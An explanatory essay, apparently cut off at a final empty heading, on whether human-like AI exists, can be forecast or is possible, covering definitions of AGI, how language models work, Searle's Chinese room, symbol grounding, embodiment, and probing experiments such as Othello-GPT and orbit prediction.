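# Human-like artificial intelligence: whether it is near, whether its arrival can be predicted, and whether it is possible

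## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Human-like AI would be a machine that also thinks and understands as a person does. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, and researchers still disagree about whether one already exists, when one will arrive, and whether one is possible.

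One position on these questions consists of three claims:

- A: No existing technology thinks or understands the world as people do.
- B: Nobody can reliably predict the date of an invention that nobody has yet made.
- C: No known theory rules out very intelligent AI.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds all three views. In a podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he praised large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as useful tools but called them "nothing like" an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He uses that term for a machine that can create new explanations as people can. He considers AGI the only kind of program that nobody understands even in principle, though he expects that people one day will. He said he wished there had been enough theoretical progress for him to estimate even whether the work would be slow or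 fast.

Claim A is about the machines of 2026, and a machine built next year could make it false. Claim B is about forecasting in general, so it applies as much to a cure for Alzheimer's disease as to AI. Claim C is about what physics, mathematics and logic allow, regardless of what anyone has built.

### Human-like and human-level

A human-level system matches people's performance over a stated range of tasks, by whatever means. A human-like system thinks and understands using the same kinds of capacities as a person, whatever it is made of. A system can be one without being the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow machine, and nobody supposes that a calculator understands numbers. A six-year-old thinks and understands as people do but would fail a bar exam.

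Researchers who measure AI mostly measure its level of performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), and deliberately covers what a system accomplishes, not how. This is sensible for engineers because it lets them compare machines of any design. But a perfect score would establish human-level performance and would not settle claim A.

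A machine's performance is still evidence about how it works inside. Gustav Söderström, one of Deutsch's interviewers, argued that developers roughly copied the biological neuron and got output that resembles human output, so the simplest explanation is that the machine does what people do. Deutsch disputed the resemblance. He replied that much human output needs no new knowledge. Adding 357 to 753, for example, is mindless, a game with a fixed objective. A gardener, however, has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps conjecturing what it should be while working on it. In Deutsch's view, the machines match people only where people are applying what they already know. Söderström's argument therefore depends on how far the resemblance extends, which experiments can test.

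Some researchers think AI has reached human-level intelligence but do not claim that it closely resembles the human kind. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans have it. But Bergen, whom Johnson quotes in the university's account of the work, holds that these models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning". By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told R&D World that people understand language in much the same way as the models do. Hinton's statement directly contradicts claim A, while the San Diego argument contradicts it only if "as people do" means "as well as people do".

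### Three uses of "AGI"

The term AGI has been tied to practical uses from early on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces one definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. It covers systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need it.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a similar definition in its charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is with paid work, and "most" allows for some failures. A machine could meet this definition without ever producing an original idea, provided few jobs needed one. The autonomy requirement excludes a brilliant system that waits for instructions, which Chen and his co-authors would count as intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman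 Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that a tester would have to check the system against an ever-growing set of tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and he meant the best humans. The system would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and also control a body. Kantrowitz suggested that this was superintelligence. Hassabis answered that individual people have done these things with ordinary human brains, and he reserved "superintelligence" for feats no brain can manage, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. His answer does not fully meet the objection, because no one person has matched both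 Einstein and Mozart. Chen and his co-authors likewise point out that no individual masters every cognitive task, and they ask of a machine only what they would ask of a person.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, would drop the word "general". According to The Decoder, he objects that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In a paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who loses to programs that are not hard to write. They argue that humans in general are bad at chess and cannot see this because they compare themselves with one another. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer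 that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, since one describes an idealised brain and the other an actual one. LeCun's complaint is still a good reason to prefer "human-level", because anyone using that term has to name the tasks and the humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) chooses "a well-educated adult" as the human and adapts the tests psychologists use on people as the tasks, with a score from 0% to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the systems of 2024 and 2025 fall short of that standard because their abilities are uneven, strong on knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories. Musser notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, so OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that its model Astra might be AGI means little without a definition.

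### How the current systems work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It first turns each word in the text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Hinton explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that embeddings can show how similar two things are, whereas two bare symbols can only be the same or different. For example, the embedding for "cat" can lie near the one for "dog" and far from the one for "Tuesday". Successive layers of the network then combine the embeddings of all the words in the text, and the last layer produces the probabilities.

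Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the network passages from an enormous body of text and, at each point, look up the probability *p* that it assigned to the word that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the right word a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks this task is unlike the narrow tasks of earlier AI, because predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The dispute over claim A is whether that knowledge amounts to understanding.

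The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the network on examples of good answers and on scores that people or automatic checks give its attempts, until it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

A reasoning model is an LLM trained during post-training to write out intermediate work before it answers. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report of 2026, says such models generate and compare several results before selecting one. Much of the training uses problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding, and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that lead to right answers. The model still produces one word at a time, but it uses more computation on each question.

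An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. The LLM writes a command, for example to search the web or run code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The software that runs this loop is the harness (Kantrowitz uses the words "scaffolding" and "orchestration"), and it may also keep notes for the model to reread. Chen and his co-authors concede that even agents typically act only when a user sets them a task.

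A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends. An agent can look up a fact and use it, and the harness can store it, but the model itself doesn't change. Kantrowitz called this a "goldfish brain", and Hassabis agreed in January 2026 that nobody had yet solved the problem of making a model that keeps learning. A harness that stores information well can hide this weakness in a test, so it matters whether a result comes from the model alone or from the model and harness together. Claim A is about existing technology, so it has to hold for both.

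### Possible, feasible, near

Something is possible in principle if no law of physics, mathematics or logic rules it out. It is feasible if people who knew how could build it with an obtainable amount of energy, memory and time. It is near-term if somebody will build it within about ten years, by roughly 2036.

Deutsch's case for claim C concerns the weakest of these. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued from the universality of computation that a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, as finely as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". A program that tracked every molecule of a brain might therefore be possible but not feasible, because it could need more memory than anyone could ever assemble.

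Goldfeder and colleagues argue that any useful definition of AGI must describe something feasible. If a learner with finite energy *E* spreads it evenly over *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so no machine can be good at every computable task. This argument does not rule out human-level AI. A human brain runs on about twenty watts and covers the human range of tasks, so at least one kind of physical object can do so.

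Speakers often switch between these senses, or between a goal and one way of reaching it. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that training LLMs would never produce human-level intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He was ruling out only that method. According to Columbia Engineering's account of a talk he gave there, he believes machines can reach human-level intelligence.

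### How the claims connect

Claims A and B together seem to show that nobody can say when human-like AI will arrive. The argument needs another premise:

1. No existing technology thinks or understands as people do.
2. What is missing is a novel invention, an idea nobody yet has, and not merely more of something known.
3. Nobody can reliably predict the date of a novel invention.
4. So nobody can reliably predict the date of human-like AI.

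Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because something unfinished may need either a new principle or more of what it already uses. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that either scaling up existing ideas will be enough or AGI needs "one or two more really big, insightful innovations", and he leans towards the second. If he is wrong, claim B could be true but not apply to AI, and forecasters could try extending the measured trends. The answer may also differ between the two goals, since engineers might reach human-level performance by improving what they have but need a new idea for human-like understanding.

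Even with step 2, we can conclude only that the date is unknown, not that it is far off. The summary of Deutsch's talk in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin) records that he saw no sign of AGI being imminent. But in the 2012 essay he thought it plausible that a single idea stood in the way. If so, someone could have that idea next week. Claim B therefore doesn't support the conclusion that human-like AI is not near.

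Claim C is independent of A and B. Showing that a machine is possible in theory doesn't show whether anyone has built it or when anyone will. Likewise, a machine that thought the way people do but was no cleverer than a child would refute A, but it would leave open whether a very intelligent machine is possible in theory.

People do in fact combine the claims in different ways.

| A: no current system thinks as people do | B: nobody can date a novel invention | C: no theory forbids very intelligent AI | Who holds this |
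|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | David Deutsch |
| Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Demis Hassabis, roughly |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Geoffrey Hinton, roughly |
| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Dario Amodei, perhaps |
| Accepts | Either | Rejects | John Searle, on Deutsch's reading |
| Rejects | Either | Rejects | No known holder |

Hassabis rejects B in practice, since he expects breakthroughs that nobody has made but still gives a date. In January 2026 he said five to ten years, though the newsletter The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* reports a shorter figure. He partly agrees with A. He calls today's systems "nowhere near" the highest human creativity, but he credits video models with some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. LeCun accepts A and C. He told an audience at Brown University that current systems "fool us into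 thinking they are smart", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He belongs in the first or second row, depending on his view of B.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in remarks later carried by Fortune (2023), that machines will become much more intelligent than people. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he also compares prediction to looking into fog, where the next year or two are clear and everything beyond is blank. That claim is broader than B because it applies to every ten-year forecast, whether or not an invention is involved. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the Davos audience that models would do "Nobel-level" research within two years. That is a dated prediction about performance, and we can only infer from it that he rejects A.

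The philosopher Searle is in the table because Deutsch counts him among those who think AGI is impossible. Searle himself objected to the idea that running a program could be enough for a mind. He allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain might think, so he rejects C only if "AI" means a computer program.

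## What it would take to understand as people do

Defenders of claim A need some idea of what understanding is, and they have had several. Searle held that brains produce understanding and that a program alone cannot. Others take it to be a connection between words and things, experience gained through a body, or the ability to create explanations. A machine might meet one of these standards and fail the rest.

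### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because Schank's group had given it a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

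Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he sends back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer that follows such rules does nothing he hasn't done, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

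The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle meant his argument to cover any program, which would include LLMs even though their rules aren't written by hand like those of Schank's group. In principle, he could work through an LLM's arithmetic on paper. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per word, so at one operation per second he would take over 6,000 years to produce one word. Some critics doubt that anyone's intuitions about such cases are reliable, and the philosopher Mark Sprevak denies that a person could run every program.

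The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only part of a system, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands, since we can describe digestion as information processing too.

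But memorising the rules may not make the man identical with the system. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would express memories and opinions from the program and its database, not Searle's own, and he wouldn't know what they were. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence that the other person doesn't understand it. Searle had already answered an early version of this idea. He wrote that the supposed Chinese speaker inside him knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that his critics were assuming the understanding they had to prove.

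Searle would notice that he doesn't understand Chinese, and this supports premise 2. But it shows only that running a program doesn't make the runner understand, and leaves open whether anything else in the room does. Cole's argument identifies who would understand if anyone did, but gives no reason to think anyone does.

Other critics agree with Searle about the room but propose a different machine. In this "robot reply", the computer controls a body with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and his work is the same as before. He also observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, by adding a causal connection with the world.

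In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding. This argument is less persuasive than the original Chinese room. Someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would also see only chemicals moving between cells and no understanding, yet brains do understand. Searle therefore needs another reason to think that understanding depends on the material rather than the pattern. He treats which materials would work as an empirical question, like whether anything but chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis,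 and he doesn't identify the causal power he has in mind.

### Words and the things they stand for

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply, but he has also supported a version of the robot reply. His 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* explains how the two fit together. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and nothing else. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never reaches anything that isn't a word. His argument runs roughly like this:

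1. A symbol means something to a system only if the system can connect it with what it stands for by a route that doesn't consist entirely of other symbols.
2. A computer that handles only symbols has no such route.
3. So its symbols mean nothing to it, and whatever meaning they have comes from the people who read them.

Harnad's remedy was for a machine to learn to sort what its sensors pick up into categories, and then attach names to the categories. Once it had grounded "horse" and "stripes", it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it saw. So a machine needs direct contact with only some of the things it has words for. Searle would say that a camera merely supplies more symbols. Harnad answers that turning light into a signal isn't symbol manipulation, so the man in the room isn't doing everything the machine does.

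Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders, and small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, locate the breakdown at the point where a good reply depends on circumstances that the octopus can't observe. The argument behind the story has four steps:

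1. Meaning is a relation between the words people use and what they intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A language model's training text contains the words but not the intentions or the things.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on text does not learn meaning.

A current chatbot can give passable advice about bears and sticks, which suggests that the octopus in Bender and Koller's story fails partly because it has seen so little text. This doesn't refute their argument, because the chatbot's training text includes many accounts of bears and the octopus's included none. Testing the principle would require a situation that no text resembles, which is hard to find when a model has processed much of what people have written.

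Bender and other colleagues later coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Freire and colleagues defended the phrase in 2026 and said that people often misread it. They take it to mean that training gives a model nothing like the relation to meaning that people get from dealing with things and communicating with one another. In their view, this is compatible with LLMs having real capacities and a learned internal structure.

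Premise 1 is the easiest to dispute, because it makes reference to the outside world part of the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill prefer a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its role in thought. Part of what "dog" means, for example, is that if we classify something as a dog, we can infer that it is an animal. The theory is attractive for words such as "therefore" and "justice", since nobody can point to what they stand for.

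Text contains much information about such relations. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces the idea to a 1950s linguistics hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. An LLM also adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding text, so the numbers that represent "play" in "the children play" differ from those for "play" in "theatrical play". Freire and colleagues still doubt that Piantadosi and Hill's theory fits LLMs, because they think the processing in an LLM doesn't resemble the inferences the theory describes, and that human concepts draw on mental representations that existed before language and that LLMs lack.

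Another question is what a web of relations is about. An underground map without names shows which stations connect, but someone who had never left the house couldn't tell which city it belonged to. But the larger the map, the fewer cities it could fit. Experiments can partly answer whether the web inside an LLM matches the world closely enough, and researchers have looked inside models to find out.

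Premise 2 was true of the early language models but isn't true of most leading systems now. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that many of the most powerful models also take in images, audio or video, which they convert into the same kind of units as words. Agents also get results back from their actions. When an agent runs code that crashes, the crash is an event that nobody had to describe in words first. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools. This shows how much access to outside facts can improve performance, although a database also consists of symbols.

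A camera image of a dog is different, because a dog caused it. If training links such images to the word "dog", the model has at least the beginnings of the route Harnad asked for. So Bender and Koller's argument, as it stands, no longer covers the leading systems. Its defenders would have to show that the images and actions in today's training are too few, or of the wrong kind, to ground what the models write.

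### Experience in a body

A child learns that cups fall and water spills long before reading about it. LeCun often illustrates this in his talks with a calculation. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, and hardly any of it is language. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the body itself. In a 2021 paper she listed "intelligence is all in the brain" among the fallacies of AI research. Their shared argument looks something like this:

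1. People understand ordinary objects through years of seeing, moving and handling them.
2. Nobody can understand such objects as people do without experience of that kind.
3. Existing AI systems have had little or none of it.
4. So they do not understand ordinary objects as people do.

Freire and colleagues also describe a social version. Human reasoning develops among people who correct one another and hold one another to shared rules. An LLM is trained on text produced by that social life, but it hasn't taken part in it in the same way.

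Keller and Eisenmann discuss an experiment in which the lack of experience seems to show. Psychologists use stories to test whether children can track other people's beliefs. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label but can't see inside will believe the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could pass such tests. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn, the model failed to account for the change. Ullman concluded that such models probably couldn't track beliefs at all. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors had a simpler cause. The models hadn't worked out that a person can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared.

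This partly supports LeCun, since any sighted child learns the missing fact by looking. But a sentence was often enough to supply it, which counts against premise 2. People blind from birth have never seen a transparent bag either, yet they know that others can see what is inside one. But they do have touch, movement and the company of other people. Nobody has ever grown up without any bodily experience, so we can't learn from human cases whether some of it is necessary.

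LeCun and Mitchell also disagree about what machines would need in order to understand as people do. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works from video and similar data, which they could do without arms or legs. If Mitchell is right, learning from such data may not be enough.

### Choosing problems and creating explanations

Deutsch's case for claim A depends neither on the body nor on the chemistry of the brain, since he thinks a program could be a mind. His standard concerns what a thinker does. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he denied that human thinking consists in turning motivations into actions, or prompts into output. "It is primarily about choosing motivations," he said. He compared thinking with science, in which people notice a problem, guess at explanations, and then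 criticise and test their guesses. Applied to today's machines, his view gives this argument:

1. To think as people do is above all to choose one's own problems and to create explanations that solve them.
2. Existing systems work on problems that people set them, with explanations that people have already created.
3. So existing systems do not think as people do.

Premise 1 seems to leave out a lot of ordinary thinking. Someone who reads about the burnt hamburger and realises that the man didn't eat it has understood the story without adding anything to human knowledge. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, can reply that even a reader has to guess what a writer means and drop the guesses that don't fit. But if that much conjecture is enough, a model that works out the sense of an ambiguous story may already be doing some of it. Otherwise, Deutsch is describing human thought at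 its most creative, and most human understanding is less creative than that.

Premise 2 is about the facts of 2026 and may not stay true. People didn't choose their most basic motives either. Keller and Eisenmann point out that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and that complicated aims such as protecting territory and forming social bonds grew out of this. They cite evidence that trained networks also develop intermediate objectives that their developers didn't specify. Deutsch would want more, because an intermediate objective still serves a goal that came from somewhere else. People can reject the goal itself, as a hunger striker does.

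In Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered Deutsch a test. Deutsch had joined live from Oxford as a surprise for Altman, whose favourite book was Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* reported that Altman took up a remark Deutsch had made about Einstein. Altman asked him to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

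Deutsch reasonably asks for the story as well as the theory, because a program could in principle hit on the right equations by trying an enormous number of them, without explaining anything. But the test needs careful handling. If OpenAI told GPT-8 to work on quantum gravity, OpenAI would have chosen the problem. A model trained on physicists' memoirs could also write a convincing account of a discovery it had made in a quite different way, so an examiner would want the full record of its work. And only a pass would be informative, since physicists can think and yet have looked for a theory of quantum gravity for about a century without success.

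### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Some critics infer from a model's failure at a particular task that it lacks the corresponding ability. Ullman reasoned this way about models' grasp of other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann also cite Shojaee and colleagues, who in 2025 took failures on enlarged versions of logic puzzles to mean that reasoning models don't think. In Keller and Eisenmann's view, both inferences treat a mental ability as something a system either has at the human level or lacks entirely. People have such abilities to different degrees, and children acquire them gradually. For a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, and six-year-olds have some grasp of other people's beliefs.

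Searle answered this objection in 1980 and agreed with most of it. He understood English fully, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all. But he claimed that a computer, like his car, has no understanding at all. Someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees must still give a reason to think machines have any. The objection also doesn't defeat Harnad's argument or the octopus thought experiment, because neither relies on a list of tasks that machines fail.

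Understanding may also come in different kinds. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026) that separates accounts based on ability from accounts based on internal models. On an ability account, a system understands if it reliably succeeds at the relevant tasks. On a model-based account, it also needs suitable internal representations of the world, so a system could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Lin similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human kind, which comes with a body and experience. He thinks current LLMs have substantial functional understanding within limited areas, but not the human kind, because they lack a body, don't keep learning and have no stable internal state.

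If Lin is right, claim A is true, but LLMs also understand many things. The appeal to degrees and kinds is a strong reply to people who say that the models understand nothing. It is weaker against claim A, which is only about understanding as people do, though a defender of claim A must still say how close a resemblance to human understanding would be enough.

A single success proves no more than a single failure, and patterns of error are better evidence than either. If a model makes mistakes where people do, and the same explanations help both, they are more likely to be working in similar ways. Pi and colleagues' study is useful because they identified the knowledge the model was missing and then tested what happened when the model had it.

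### Which machines each argument covers

Only Searle's argument applies to every computer, whatever its sensors or training. The other arguments allow that a machine of a different design might understand as people do, and they differ in what would count against them.

| Argument | Machines it covers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese room | Any computer, so far as it relies on its program | Evidence that brains understand because of the computation they carry out, whatever carries it out |
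| Harnad's grounding problem | Any computer whose symbols connect only with other symbols | A text-trained system that gets a camera and can name what it sees with almost no further training |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | Systems trained only on text | A text-trained system that copes reliably with situations unlike anything in its text |
| Bodily experience (LeCun, Mitchell) | Systems with little experience of the physical world; for Mitchell, also those that only watch | A system without that experience that handles unfamiliar objects in its reasoning as people do, and makes the same mistakes |
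| Deutsch's criterion | Programs that exist now, but not programs in general | A system that picks a problem nobody gave it, solves it with a new explanation, and has a record showing how |

No behaviour could count as evidence against Searle's view. He accepted that people who knew nothing else about a robot would credit it with a mind if it acted like a person in a wide range of situations, but he thought they should stop doing so once they learned that a program produced the behaviour. Evidence against his view would have to come from the brain. If surgeons replaced a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same computation, and she found that she could still follow a story in Chinese, she would have good reason to think Searle was wrong. Other people would have only her report, and Searle would say that a program could produce the same report without understanding.

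## What experiments find inside current models

If an LLM correctly answers that a ball will roll off a tilted table, it may have some representation of balls and slopes, or it may only have learned which words tend to follow such questions. Researchers call a representation a world model if it tracks the things in some part of the world and how they change, and the system uses it to predict and act. Correct answers don't show whether a system has a world model, so researchers test for one more directly.

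One method is probing. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the activations, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers can change the activations partway through and check whether the output changes to match.

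Researchers can also study how a model generalises. They fine-tune it, or train it a little further on a new task, and test it on cases that the new examples didn't cover. A few examples always fit many patterns, and every learner favours some patterns over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A model that has learned how planets move should favour patterns that make sense for planets.

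### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's discs. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) reports that probes of the model's activations could recover the state of the board at each move. It quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models".

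The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe can't show which information the network uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that simple probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whose turn it was. They therefore trained their own networks on 20 million games and tested how these generalised. Nearly all the moves the networks rated most likely were legal (99.9% for the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs).

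They then gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat such lists alike. Two scores measure this:

- Respecting the board = the probability of giving two lists the same label if they lead to the same board.
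- Distinguishing boards = 1 − the probability of giving two lists the same label if they lead to different boards.

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An otherwise identical network that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not made the transformer rely more on the board.

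The Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had only needed to know the legal moves in training. Other researchers who examined an Othello model's computations described them as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb.

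But Vafa and colleagues' own data also give some support to Ng's view. When they fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the network with no Othello training. It must have learned a good deal about the board to do that much better. Othello-GPT probably has a partial world model that is detailed where the game required detail and unreliable elsewhere.

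### Planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits, such as the tides.

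Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, would also have learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

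According to Newton, how a planet moves next depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities and fine-tuned the transformer on each. If the transformer had represented planets in Newton's terms, it should have generalised easily from these datasets. Instead, it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

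Next, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. They used our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points along each orbit. The transformer predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger version, it learned from 9,000 solar systems and then predicted the strength of the force in 1,000 others. The researchers also gave it the true strength at two points on each new orbit. Because masses don't change along an orbit, it only had to work out how the force varies with distance.

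They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the transformer's predictions and got five different laws of gravity. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. For comparison, they ran a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar cases it had seen. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times. So the fine-tuning examples were good enough for a learner that had the right quantities, which the transformer apparently lacked.

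Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three LLMs from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the missing values. They repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor. All three models could have written out Newton's law if asked, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The test therefore measured whether the models would recognise that the law applied, which is fair to expect of someone who understands it. However, the test was small, and long lists of numbers are an awkward way to question an LLM.

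### Recovering Newton's law

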